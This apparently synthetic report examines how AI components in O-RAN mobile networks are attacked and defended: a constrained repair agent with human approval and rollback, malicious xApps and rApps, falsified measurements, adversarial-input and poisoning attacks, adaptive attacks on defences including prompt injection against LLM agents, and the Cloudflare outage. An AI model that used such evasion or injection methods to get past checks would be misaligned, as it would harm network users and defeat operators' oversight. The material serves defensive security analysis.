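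### One routing change, from proposal to live network

Suppose a core router sends downloads to two regional routers, East and West, over separate links that can each carry 100 gigabits per second. East and West also have a link to each other. In the afternoon, each region downloads 40 gigabits per second. The core router's link to West then starts losing packets, and a repair agent proposes sending all of West's downloads through East.

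The agent may read alarms and propose routes for these three routers, but it can't apply a route or open the subscriber database. Its access expires after 30 minutes, in line with the NGMN Alliance's recommendation that agents get access only when they need it and lose it when the task ends. If a customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction, the worst result is a bad proposal for these three routers. Fixed code then checks that the proposal has the right format and matches an open maintenance record.

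In formal checking, a program reads the configuration of every router and calculates where each would send data for every destination. It then checks the result against the operator's rules, for instance that every phone stays reachable if any single link fails. Batfish, an open-source tool, analyses configurations this way. In this example, the program finds that data would loop if the link between East and West broke, because East's only remaining path to West would lead back through the core router, which would send the data to East again. The agent adds a condition that cancels the new route if that link fails.

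A **digital twin** is a simulated copy of the network that engineers keep matched to the real one. A simulation with every link working would have missed the loop, but the twin can test traffic volumes, which the formal check ignored. In the afternoon, the link to East would carry 80 gigabits per second, well within its capacity. In the evening, when traffic is 50% higher, it would need to carry 120. The agent therefore reduces its proposal to half of West's downloads, which lowers the evening load to 60 + 30 = 90. The new version goes through the formal check again.

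(A sandbox is a more general term for an isolated place to test software. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, published a framework for machine-learning sandboxes in 5G and later networks in 2022, as Recommendation Y.3181. An operator can use one to test the agent itself before giving it any access to the live network.)

**Approval.** The engineer sees the loss figures taken directly from the core router, the results of both checks and the plan for undoing the change. She also knows that a stadium in East is hosting a match tonight, which last week's traffic data doesn't reflect. If East's own downloads reach 75 gigabits per second, the total would be 105. She cuts the share to a quarter of West's downloads, for a total of 90, and sends a technician to repair the faulty link.

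In a **staged rollout**, the system moves 1% of West's phones to the new route, then 5%, then 25%, waiting for results after each step. If West has 40,000 phones and the new route doesn't work at all, 400 lose service instead of 10,000. The first stage would not reveal an overload, though, because 1% of West's traffic adds only 0.6 gigabits per second even in the evening.

**Automatic reversal.** The core router keeps the old routes and restores them if packet loss on the new path rises above a set level or the operations centre doesn't confirm the change within ten minutes. Many routers already have such a confirmation timer, which is useful because a bad route may prevent the centre from sending an undo command. Deleting data and restarting equipment are good candidates for the list of actions that always need approval, because restoring the old settings doesn't recover the data or undo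 the interruption to service.

Operators can require approval for every change at first, then relax that requirement as results come in. The NGMN Alliance suggests running agents under supervision first, then giving them more responsibility if they perform well. It warns that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass the tests it once passed. A new version of the underlying language model creates the same problem, so a good record with the old version shouldn't automatically count for the new one.

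Engineers also need a way to stop an agent during a change. An immediate stop could leave some of West's phones on a route that nobody is watching, so the NGMN Alliance wants the emergency switch to trigger an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs.

**Audit records.** If the change goes wrong anyway, engineers have to find out which step failed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that splits diagnosis into four logged stages, so that engineers can find the faulty one, correct it and rerun the work from there. Saving every log and measurement that an agent reads would be expensive, so the study recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full data. Investigators can use a hash to check that the data hasn't changed since the agent read it, provided the agent has no permission to edit the record.

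## Whether conventional controls keep attackers away from the AI

The repair agent in the routing example could do little harm because it was only allowed to propose routes for three routers. Supporters of conventional security want to protect every AI component this way. Whether this works depends largely on what access the attacker already has.

Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, list six parties that could attack a model in O-RAN, or that an outsider could use to reach one:

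- the developer of an xApp or rApp;
- the developer of the RIC software underneath;
- the provider of the container software, which keeps programs apart on a shared server;
- the hardware supplier;
- a company that supplies training data or finished models;
- the owner of a phone.

An app developer controls only its own app, while a hardware supplier could in principle control everything that runs on its machines. A phone can only change its own behaviour and observe how the network responds. The list leaves out partner operators, which matter in shared networks, where their cells report to the same RIC.

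### An attacker inside the platform

Salim S.I. and Lin examined what a malicious or faulty xApp could do to an open-source near-real-time RIC, the reference version from the O-RAN Software Community. They found three weaknesses:

- An xApp could crash the component that handles E2 messages by sending it a reply to a request that nobody had made.
- A management function that shuts down all E2 services accepted commands from any xApp.
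- An xApp could pose as the E2 component on the internal network, so that E2 traffic passed through the xApp.

The researchers built a single xApp that could carry out six of the attacks they found. None of the three weaknesses involves fooling a model, and each has a conventional remedy. The E2 component can discard replies that don't match a request, the management function can check permissions, and mutual TLS would expose the impostor because it lacks the right certificate. But a legitimate xApp with a bug could also send the message that causes the crash. Signing wouldn't prevent that, so the operator has to fix the component that crashes.

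These flaws were in reference software, and a commercial RIC may not have them. Salim S.I. and Lin didn't measure how much service degrades when E2 fails.

In *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) argue that a malicious xApp is a more likely threat than a fake base station or a jammer because it costs the attacker less. Their example is traffic steering, in which several xApps work together to choose a cell for each phone. A hostile xApp could flood the RIC's message router with requests, or send false routing tables that cut the steering xApp off from its data. Either attack would stop the AI from working without tampering with its model.

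If the hostile xApp could also read and write the shared data store, it could attack the models too. It might copy a model or work out whether a particular person's phone was in the training data. Dayaratne and colleagues didn't test any of this.

A lot depends on whether a hostile xApp can write to the store. Chiejina and colleagues assumed that it could when they attacked the interference xApp. They had some basis for this, because one of the studies that Dayaratne and colleagues cite for the store's weak protection came from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own security group. That group's rules now require access checks. The experiment therefore shows how much harm the attack can do without access control, but gives little evidence of how often access control would fail.

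A rule only helps if the software follows it, though. Villa and colleagues describe a testing tool that showed open-source policy servers often didn't support TLS or OAuth at all. An operator would be wise to run such tests on the product it is buying, since the vendor may have built it on the same open-source code.

### A supplier with a valid signature

*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes five ways an rApp can become dangerous. The vendor may be malicious, or someone may have broken into an honest vendor's build system. An honest rApp may have more permissions than it needs. An attacker may have taken over the environment the rApp runs in, or the system that administers it.

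Riggio points out that if the vendor is malicious or its build system is compromised, the attack goes ahead even though the platform's access controls work as designed. The rApp has a valid identity and uses only permissions that the operator gave it. It could, for instance, shift handover thresholds slightly, so that one group of customers gets worse service while the network's figures stay within their normal variation. Riggio's cases are scenarios rather than experiments, but the argument doesn't really need an experiment, because a malicious vendor would sign its own rApp and the signature would be valid.

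An rApp that is not malicious can still have too many permissions. The power-saving rApp, for example, might be able to read detailed records of phone movements when it needs only the traffic in each cell. Monitoring is unlikely to flag this because the operator authorised the access. The right defence is least privilege, which limits the rApp to the data it needs, and improving the model would not replace it.

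Suppliers of training data can do damage even earlier. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) summarises work that found that poisoned data can distort the choice of which measurements a model uses as inputs, and the settings for its training. If engineers later discover the bad records and retrain on clean data, some of the damage may remain unless they also choose the inputs and settings again.

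### A partner that misreports

When operators share a network, one company's cells may report to a RIC that also serves another company. Those cells need valid certificates and permission to send measurements. The company that owns them may have a reason to falsify the measurements, for example if it earns money for each phone its cells serve.

In a testbed attack called APATE, a cell falsified its own performance figures so that the traffic-steering software would send it more phones. It received 248.5% more than it should have. At that rate, a cell that should have served 20 phones would end up with about 70, and their owners would probably get slower service than the reported figures suggested.

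The same researchers built a detector called MARRS, an autoencoder that learns how measurements across the network normally relate to each other. It classified cells' behaviour with an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978. If both figures come from the same test, about 18% of the test data must have been malicious, which is far more than an operator should expect. If the test errors were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, and only one record in 1,000 was malicious in live use, about five out of six alarms would be false. An alarm might still justify an investigation, but an operator shouldn't disconnect a partner's cell over a single one.

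The operator could support the detector with a simpler check, comparing the speed a cell reported it could deliver with the speeds phones got after moving there. If a cell keeps reporting room for 50 megabits per second but delivers 10, either it is faulty or its reports are deliberately false. The operators can specify in their contract what happens then.

A partner's base station may also send false figures because someone has hijacked it. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, considered that case along with attackers on the E2 link. They went through six uses of the near-real-time RIC and judged how much harm false measurements could do in each:

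| Use | Likely harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic steering | Wrong handovers, lost connections | High |
| Energy saving | Cells switched off while phones need them | High |
| Sharing out radio capacity | Missed targets for service quality | Moderate |
| Guarantees to business customers | Broken contracts | Moderate |
| Beamforming with many antennas | Weaker signals | Moderate |
| Estimating users' experience | Bad settings in apps that use the estimates | Low |

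Their example for radio capacity is an xApp that gives a phone extra blocks when its throughput is too low. If the xApp adds one block for every missing 2 megabits per second, a report that understates throughput by 10 megabits per second gets the phone five blocks it doesn't need, which other phones then can't use.

The severity ratings are the researchers' own judgement. Their experiment tested only whether a neural network could spot false figures, not what an xApp would do with them. The set-up closely resembled the test of the telemetry detector described earlier, but here the neural network caught between 62% and 99% of the false records. It did best when the changes were large and it had many consecutive records to compare.

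An attacker could therefore stay hidden by exaggerating less, but would probably do less damage. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an xApp that decides once a second but four to five times too slow for a 10-millisecond loop. Neither test used values chosen to fool a particular model.

### An attacker with only a radio or a phone

Some attackers don't need access to the operator's internal systems. Phones have to report how well they receive nearby cells, because the network uses those reports to plan handovers. Authentication confirms that a report comes from a real subscriber's phone, but not that the report is accurate.

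A single phone that sends false data will mostly affect its own service. A large group of hijacked phones could do more damage, and *From Telemetry to Intelligence* lists such groups among the threats to models on both RICs. The survey also describes a proposed defence in which one xApp estimates how risky each phone is, another looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages recovery.

Few experiments have tested attacks of this kind in O-RAN. Villa and colleagues link 26 threats in the specifications to phones, but found no experiment on any of them among the papers they collected. They suggest that researchers regard phone security as a topic for older networks, where others have studied it at length. They still want new tests, because the RIC adds control points that old attacks might now influence. Ergu and colleagues' attack on radio allocation suggests that such tests are needed.

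A jammer doesn't need a certificate to transmit, so the operator can't stop it by revoking one. Engineers can at least track down a hostile transmitter, because it has to be within range.

### One false report, checked at every step

One version of the interference xApp reads performance figures, which a hijacked base station could falsify. For example, the station could report that 3% of the data blocks in its cell are corrupted when a jammer is corrupting 30%. In Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, a report like this travels over the E2 link to a controller in the RIC, then to a program that prepares the data, and then into the database where the xApp reads it.

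| Control | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Is the sender a known base station? | Passes |
| IPsec | Did anyone alter the report on the way? | Passes |
| Replay protection | Is this an old message sent again? | Passes |
| Filter for known attacks | Does the message contain a known attack pattern? | Passes |
| Range and rate checks | Is 3% a possible value, and do reports arrive at a normal rate? | Passes |
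| Database permissions | May this program write the record, and may the xApp read it? | Passes |
| Signature and attestation | Is the xApp's code the version that the operator accepted? | Passes |
| Command permissions | May the xApp report "no interference" for this cell? | Passes |
| Security log | Who sent what, and when? | Keeps the false figure with the sender's identity |

The xApp still receives the wrong number even though every control works as intended. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate "data-level" threat, and they built their telemetry detector to address it. The log will help investigators later, but only if someone suspects a problem.

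IPsec would stop the same false figure if it came from an outsider on the E2 link, and the database permissions would stop it if it came from a neighbouring xApp. A transmitter that distorts the signal at the antenna is harder to deal with, because the base station then accurately reports the distorted signal it measured.

(A hijacked base station has little to gain from this particular lie, since it can ruin service in its own cell without involving the xApp. False reports are more useful to an attacker when the RIC's decision affects other cells, as it does in traffic steering.)

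### Which attacks deserve a special defence

The gaps in access control don't all justify the cost of a defence inside the model. Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, argue that only some attacks on models are a substantial risk to mobile networks, and that operators shouldn't pay to defend against the rest. Sanon and Schotten work at DFKI, a German research centre for AI. The paper sorts 12 entries, most of them a single method for calculating false inputs, into four groups:

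| Group | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A reasonable chance of success, with measurable damage | 5 |
| Solvable | Practical, but existing techniques can stop it | 3 |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely unless the operator is negligent | 2 |
| Impractical | Possible, but too expensive for the attacker | 2 |

Operators need a robust model only against the realistic group of attacks. One of the solvable attacks, for example, depends on sending a model many inputs and studying its outputs, so an operator can stop it by monitoring and limiting queries, which are conventional controls.

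Part of the argument is a simple calculation. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, an attacker controls 1% of its inputs, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its overall accuracy is then

0.99 × 95% = 94.05%.

If all mistakes were equally harmful, a robust model that lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy wouldn't be worth using, because it would add more mistakes than the attacker causes. But an attacker will choose the most harmful mistake available. If a mistake on an attacked input does as much harm as 20 ordinary mistakes, a robust model is worth using even if its accuracy falls to about 79%. Sanon and colleagues accept that some errors do far more harm than others, and give loan fraud as an example, but they don't estimate the harm for any network function.

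All five attacks that the paper ranks as realistic require complete knowledge of the model, yet the paper elsewhere calls attacks of that type the "least practical". It also considers another attack, DeepFool, unrealistic partly because it requires access to the model.

Habler and colleagues describe how attackers can get around this requirement by working out the false input on a substitute model. Gajjar and colleagues did this on their testbed. The five attacks may therefore be realistic after all, but for a reason not included in the ranking.

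Sanon and colleagues report no experiments. They say the risk is hard to measure because few models are in live use and real-world data is scarce. Their ranking deals mainly with how an attacker calculates a false input. An operator must also consider how the attacker would deliver it, and conventional controls would block delivery by several of the attackers described above.

### Patching and retraining

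| | Conventional controls | AI-specific protections |
|---|---|---|
| What they guard | Access to data, software, links and commands | The model's answers, and the data it learns from |
| What they assume | Those with valid credentials are honest, and their permissions are no wider than necessary | The attack is within a set size, or resembles what the defenders prepared for |
| Which failures they miss | False reports from a genuine sender, backdoors in signed models, distorted radio signals, honest mistakes by the model | Stolen passwords, a takeover of the RIC, a crash of the E2 component |
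| How engineers repair a fault | They patch the software, revoke a certificate or narrow a permission | They collect new examples, retrain the model and test it again |
| How they test success | Mostly pass or fail: does the RIC refuse an xApp with an expired certificate? | By rates: what share of altered inputs does the model still classify correctly? |

The crash that Salim S.I. and Lin discovered is a good example of a flaw that a patch can fix. A programmer can add a check for replies that don't match any request, then resend the message that caused the crash to confirm that the component keeps running. No other software has to change, and every operator that installs the patch gets the same protection.

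Engineers have to retrain a model that misses a certain kind of false report, because it has no single faulty line of code to correct. They need enough examples of the attack to train on, which they may not have if it happened only once. Retraining may also make the model worse at something it used to do well, so they have to repeat all the old tests. The retrained model might recognise 95% of similar attacks instead of 60%, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

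Patching takes time because the vendor has to write the patch, and the operator has to test it and install it at what may be thousands of sites. Many intrusions exploit flaws for which a patch has existed for years.

### What real intruders have used

Supporters of conventional security can fairly point out that telecom intruders have seldom needed sophisticated methods. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which became public in 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into several large American telecom companies. Cisco reported in February 2025 that in all but one of the incidents it had investigated, the intruders got into its equipment with valid login details. In the other, they had apparently used a flaw known since 2018. In August 2025, US and allied security agencies said the hackers had been very successful with publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use any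 unknown ones.

Attackers have also caused large outages without targeting an AI model. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar and disrupted service for about 24 million customers. An attacker with that much access has little reason to study how a classifier identifies interference.

Villa and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers publish fewer repetitive demonstrations of attacks on models and do more work on the "plumbing" of O-RAN, especially the distributed unit and the internal links. Of the 32 attacks in the research they collected, only seven don't involve xApps or the near-real-time RIC. They attribute this partly to convenience, since anyone can download an open-source RIC, while a realistic management system is hard to build in a laboratory.

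Their count of software flaws should be read with some caution for the same reason. Four papers account for 23 of the 27 recorded vulnerabilities, and three people account for 24. Several major programs have no recorded flaws, possibly because nobody has looked hard enough.

*Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* reports that, as of 2024, about 60% of the risks identified through the O-RAN ALLIANCE's risk assessment process concerned denial of service or degraded performance. An attacker could cause either by fooling a model, but flooding a link or crashing a component is usually easier.

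None of the O-RAN research described here documents an attack on an AI component in a live mobile network. This is only weak evidence that such components are safe, because few xApps are in live use and a subtle attack could look like ordinary bad radio conditions. Bot filters, by contrast, face attacks every day from people who run bots and send valid web requests that no access control would refuse.

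For most operators, stolen passwords and unpatched equipment are probably the more urgent problem. An operator that hasn't switched on IPsec or limited what its xApps may write should do that before it pays for a more robust model. But an operator that shares a RIC with a partner, or runs an xApp whose training it can't inspect, has already given valid credentials to someone it may not be able to trust. It also needs a way to check the measurements and the model's behaviour.

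## Whether model defences survive an attacker who adapts, and what they cost

Once false data has reached a model, only the model itself or a check on its inputs can stop the damage. Some of these defences have looked excellent in O-RAN tests. The distilled interference xApp kept 96% accuracy, but Chiejina and colleagues may have tested it only against input changes calculated for the original model.

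### What a fair test requires

Researchers often test a defence against fixed attacks, which are not tailored to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that every defence must also be tested against an adaptive attack. In such a test, the attacker knows how the finished defence works and is bound only by the stated limits on access. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker can adapt to the new version.

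They also suggest combining the results of several attacks input by input. Suppose two attacks each fool the interference xApp on 40% of recordings, with no overlap. The xApp scores 60% against either attack alone, but only 20% against an attacker who picks the better attack for each recording.

A defence may survive an attack only because the attack is weak. To check for this, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a second version of the defence that is vulnerable by design and running the same attack on it. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence proves little. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a defence for image classifiers, and reports that adaptive tests can have bugs as well.

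Few defences do well under these conditions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and, according to NIST (2025), got past all of them. Tramèr and colleagues add that many of the underlying techniques may still have some merit.

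Defences for language-model agents have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. Adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on a model with 4 billion parameters, and by 11.5 percentage points on one with 8 billion. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. Both models are small, so an operator shouldn't expect the same rates from the model behind its repair agent. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human testers also succeeded in every case evaluated, even with limited information about the target.

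### How distillation fared in image recognition

Distillation went through this cycle years before anyone tried it in O-RAN. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one image classifier from 95% to less than 0.5%. The attack relied on the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each input value affects the output, and distillation shrank them by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also worked against a second fixed attack.

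That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) adjusted a standard attack to account for the distillation. The adjusted attack succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported 100% success on both distilled and ordinary networks. Distillation had made the harmful changes harder to find by one method, but they still existed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

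Chiejina and colleagues reported good results with distillation in O-RAN seven years after that. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) still cite those results in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* as a demonstration that the method is effective.

### Attacking defended xApps and rApps

Gajjar and colleagues tested distillation and adversarial training in O-RAN against a more realistic attacker, who controls an application on the same RIC as the target model. The attacker can see the model's inputs and outputs and can alter the inputs, but doesn't know the model's design or training data and can't send it new queries.

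For the interference xApp, they used a small over-the-air network with one software-based phone, a 5 MHz LTE channel, an open-source RIC and a jammer that transmitted a continuous wave. They recorded 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with the jammer on. These are the results for the undefended xApp, using the strongest version of the attack that didn't depend on knowing the model's design:

| Largest change allowed to any number (e) | Average change | Accuracy |
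|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.096 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 37.3% |

(Gajjar and colleagues define the average as the overall length of the change. For the spectrograms, though, the values only make sense as an average per number.)

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the attack needed large changes to make the xApp useless. It had almost no effect at e = 0.1, where Chiejina and colleagues' attacker, with complete knowledge of the model, had reduced accuracy to zero. Gajjar and colleagues' own comparison shows a smaller advantage for the attacker with complete knowledge, about 0.09 in e.

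The speed of the control loop gave the xApp some protection. Computing a new change for each spectrogram took 1.4 to 4 seconds, depending on the version of the attack, so 64.5% to 87.5% of the spectrograms went through unaltered. An attack that used a change prepared in advance avoided this delay. The xApp then failed to detect the jammer, and the phone's errors rose while its throughput fell. The researchers plot these effects as distributions and give no single figure.

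The power-saving rApp was tested on 40 days of load data from a real city network. At e = 0.5, the most effective version of the attack without inside knowledge made the rApp give a wrong answer 90.0% of the time, and the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted 68.8% of the time. At e = 0.1, the figures were 25.2% and 14.6%.

To see the effect on service, they ran the attack in a commercial emulator with three large coverage cells and six smaller capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at peak hours. Phones on those cells moved to the coverage cell, which couldn't handle the load, and download throughput dropped sharply. An output limit of the kind described earlier would have blocked the switch-off command.

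Distillation forced the attacker to raise the average change by only 0.05 to defeat the interference xApp, while adversarial training forced an increase of 0.16. No defence held once the average change reached 0.35. Results for the rApp were similar, although distillation did better there when the changes were small. In slides from July 2026, Gajjar and colleagues describe the protection from both defences as only partial.

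By interpolation in the table above, the undefended xApp does no better than a coin toss once the average change reaches about 0.14. If the increases are measured from that point, distillation raises the change an attacker needs to about 0.19, and adversarial training raises it to about 0.30, roughly double. Adversarial training had an advantage that an operator wouldn't have, because the researchers generated its altered recordings with the same stand-in model that the attacker used. The xApp was therefore trained on changes very similar to the attacker's.

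### What a larger change means for detection

The spectrogram's values appear to run from 0 to 1, so an average change of 0.30 would be almost a third of the full range. Anyone who compared the altered spectrogram with the original would see the difference immediately, but the RIC's range check could still miss it.

Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the shared data store for anomalies as future work, but they didn't test a detector, so nobody knows how many of these changes one would catch. A change prepared in advance and reused should be easier to detect, since it leaves the same pattern in every record. However, the attacker can also adapt to a detector. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that detecting such inputs is in general as hard as building a model that withstands them.

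An operator can avoid that difficulty by giving the detector evidence beyond the suspicious input itself. If the program that produces each spectrogram also signed it, the xApp could detect any later change, however small. A signature wouldn't help against a hostile transmitter, whose signal is already in the spectrogram when the program signs it. In that case the base station's error counts are a better check, because a jammer that the xApp fails to detect still corrupts data.

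### Where guarantees exist

NIST considers adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against evasion, but only the last two offer any guarantee. In a NIST presentation, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) points out that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees, which would hold however much computing power an attacker had.

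**Randomized smoothing.** The model votes on many noisy copies of an input, and the guarantee depends on how often it gives the winning answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, name the main drawback: nobody can calculate that share exactly for a neural network. A program has to estimate it by running the model many times, and the number of runs limits the guarantee. If all n runs agree, the true share is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the formula given earlier for the safe length r becomes

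r = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Runs, all in agreement | Lower bound on the true share | Guaranteed length r |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.6% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |

A change of 0.1 to each of the interference xApp's 60 performance figures has a length of 0.77. Covering that change would take about 7,000 runs at this noise level. With twice the noise, 200 runs would cover it, provided the model could still recognise a jammer.

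In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) applied randomized smoothing to language models that classify network traffic as normal or hostile. Li added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as ports, packet sizes and flags, which numbered between 14 and 27 depending on the dataset. On two datasets, between 55% and 100% of the answers were both correct and guaranteed to hold against changes equivalent to 0.05 per feature.

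This worked only because Li had also trained the models on noisy data. Without that training, the share was between 14% and 57%. On a third dataset, the standard training recipe reached only 24% at best, but training on more noisy copies raised the result to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

A smoothed model can also decline to answer when the vote is too close. Li's models declined on up to 68% of inputs when noise was added to every feature. Restricting the noise to the attacker's features cut this from 68% to 8% on one dataset. An operator would still need a fallback for those inputs.

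Li used 220 runs per input, 20 to find the likely winner and 200 to measure its share. Dayaratne and colleagues' language model, which is of similar size, took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per message. At that speed, 220 runs one after another would take about 7 to 15 seconds, which is far too slow for the near-real-time RIC, though several processors could share the work. The version of the interference xApp that reads performance figures has only 6,546 parameters, so 220 runs would need about 1.4 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do well within 10 milliseconds. Gajjar and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests because of the extra computation at each decision, but that computation is probably manageable for a model this small.

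Adding noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but radio signals may be an exception. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports no loss of accuracy from smoothing a model that identifies a signal's modulation. Received signals are already noisy, and the noisy copies made up for a shortage of training data. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that ordinary smoothing is too generic for this task because it doesn't use what engineers know about radio signals.

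**Formal verification.** Earlier work on learned network controllers mostly proved facts about one input at a time. These checks are usually quick, but each covers only a tiny part of what a controller may encounter, and an engineer must choose which inputs to check. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) check whole ranges of inputs instead. Their software compares the controller's responses to every pair of slightly different inputs in a range. It can test, for example, whether a rise in packet loss ever makes a computer send data faster, which would worsen congestion.

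Researchers have used proving programs to check controllers for video streaming, congestion control and the allocation of radio capacity. This method covered far more inputs than older checks and found harmful behaviour that wasn't obvious, but it was limited by what the proving programs could handle. *Canopy* (2024) moves the check into training, so that a congestion controller learns to satisfy the requirements it is checked against. Both approaches suit the small models common in network control much better than language models.

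### What the defences cost

The defences differ greatly in when an operator has to pay for them:

| Defence | Extra work in training | Extra work at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Eight times as many recordings in Gajjar and colleagues' test | None |
| Distillation | A second model | None |
| Randomized smoothing | Noisy copies of the data | 220 runs instead of one in Li's test |
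| Formal verification | A new proof after each retraining | None |
| Vote among 15 models | 15 models, each trained on a fifteenth of the data | 15 runs instead of one |

A near-real-time loop has 10 milliseconds to 1 second, which must also cover reading the measurements and sending the command. A defence that adds no work at each decision fits any loop that the original model fits. If 220 runs had to finish one after another, each could take at most 45 microseconds in a 10-millisecond loop, or 4.5 milliseconds in a one-second loop. Losada and colleagues warn that few defences are fast enough for O-RAN's time limits.

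Losada and colleagues measured the energy used by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote of their predictions. A poisoned record can therefore affect only one model.

With the data split into 15 parts, the models' vote was right about 80% of the time. Targeted errors, the ones the attacker wanted, stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was poisoned. With 500 parts, each model had so little data that accuracy fell to about 50%, and the defence used over 200 watt-hours more energy than with 15 parts, an increase of more than 10%. A 2-kilowatt kettle uses about 200 watt-hours in six minutes.

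These figures are a poor guide to a mobile network's electricity bill because the researchers used desktop PCs to train a standard image classifier on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Their energy comparison is between two settings of the defence, so it doesn't show how much more energy a defended model uses than an undefended one. They also point out that an attacker could work out which defence is running from its pattern of energy use, a security problem that others have largely overlooked.

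Adversarial training and smoothing usually make a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary data, and NIST regards the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. For an xApp that makes one decision a second, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 864 more mistakes a day, whether or not anyone attacks it. Vendors should therefore report accuracy and robustness for the same version of the model. NIST adds that results for different defences routinely can't be compared because researchers test them under different assumptions.

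Full adversarial training is slow because of its repeated searches. If each search takes ten steps, each about as much work as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long. An operator may not be able to do this at all. Uddin and colleagues say that training a good reinforcement learning policy already costs more than individual operators can sustain, and that many will therefore buy finished ones. An operator that buys a policy depends on the vendor for a robust model and for a new one when the network changes. Each new version also needs a new adaptive test, because the old results apply only to the old model.

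### Making attacks harder without a guarantee

Supporters of robust models can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbeatable to be useful. NIST similarly says that testing a model with attacks before deployment can't prove it safe, but can make a successful attack require more skill or effort than many attackers can manage.

Real attackers often put in little effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial system that detects fake login pages from their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than calculating the changes with an algorithm. A defence that stops these tricks would hinder such attackers, but one trained only on calculated changes might not recognise a cropped image.

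The argument is weaker against a well-funded intruder in a mobile network. Gajjar and colleagues' attacker can prepare by watching the xApp work, so against a harder target it mostly needs more computing time, and it can keep trying without anyone noticing. Having to make a larger change is a more serious obstacle, because the attacker must put that change into the live data, where the operator may see it. Adversarial training is therefore much more useful to an operator that also checks for large changes.

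## Whether fallback works in a real outage

Even a hardened model can fail, so supporters of fallback want the network to keep running without it. Cloudflare's network failed to do this on 18 November 2025. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors through servers in hundreds of cities, and it uses machine learning to detect bots. A faulty data file for the bot filter stopped most of the traffic through those servers, causing the company's worst outage since 2019.

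### How a bot filter stopped the traffic

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. The filter's model scores each web request on about 60 features, or individual traits, and reads the list of features from a file. A database query produces a new file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to the whole network so the filter can keep up with new bots.

That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions to control access more precisely. As a side effect, the query could see a second set of tables that described the same features again. Nobody had written the query to ask for only one set, so it returned duplicates, and the file more than doubled in size. The servers' software had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When a longer list arrived, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors got error pages. (Doubling 60 features gives 120,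 which should have fitted. Cloudflare doesn't explain the gap, but the file may have listed more features than the model was using.)

Nothing was wrong with the trained model. The fault lay in the ordinary software that supplies it with data.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' traffic |
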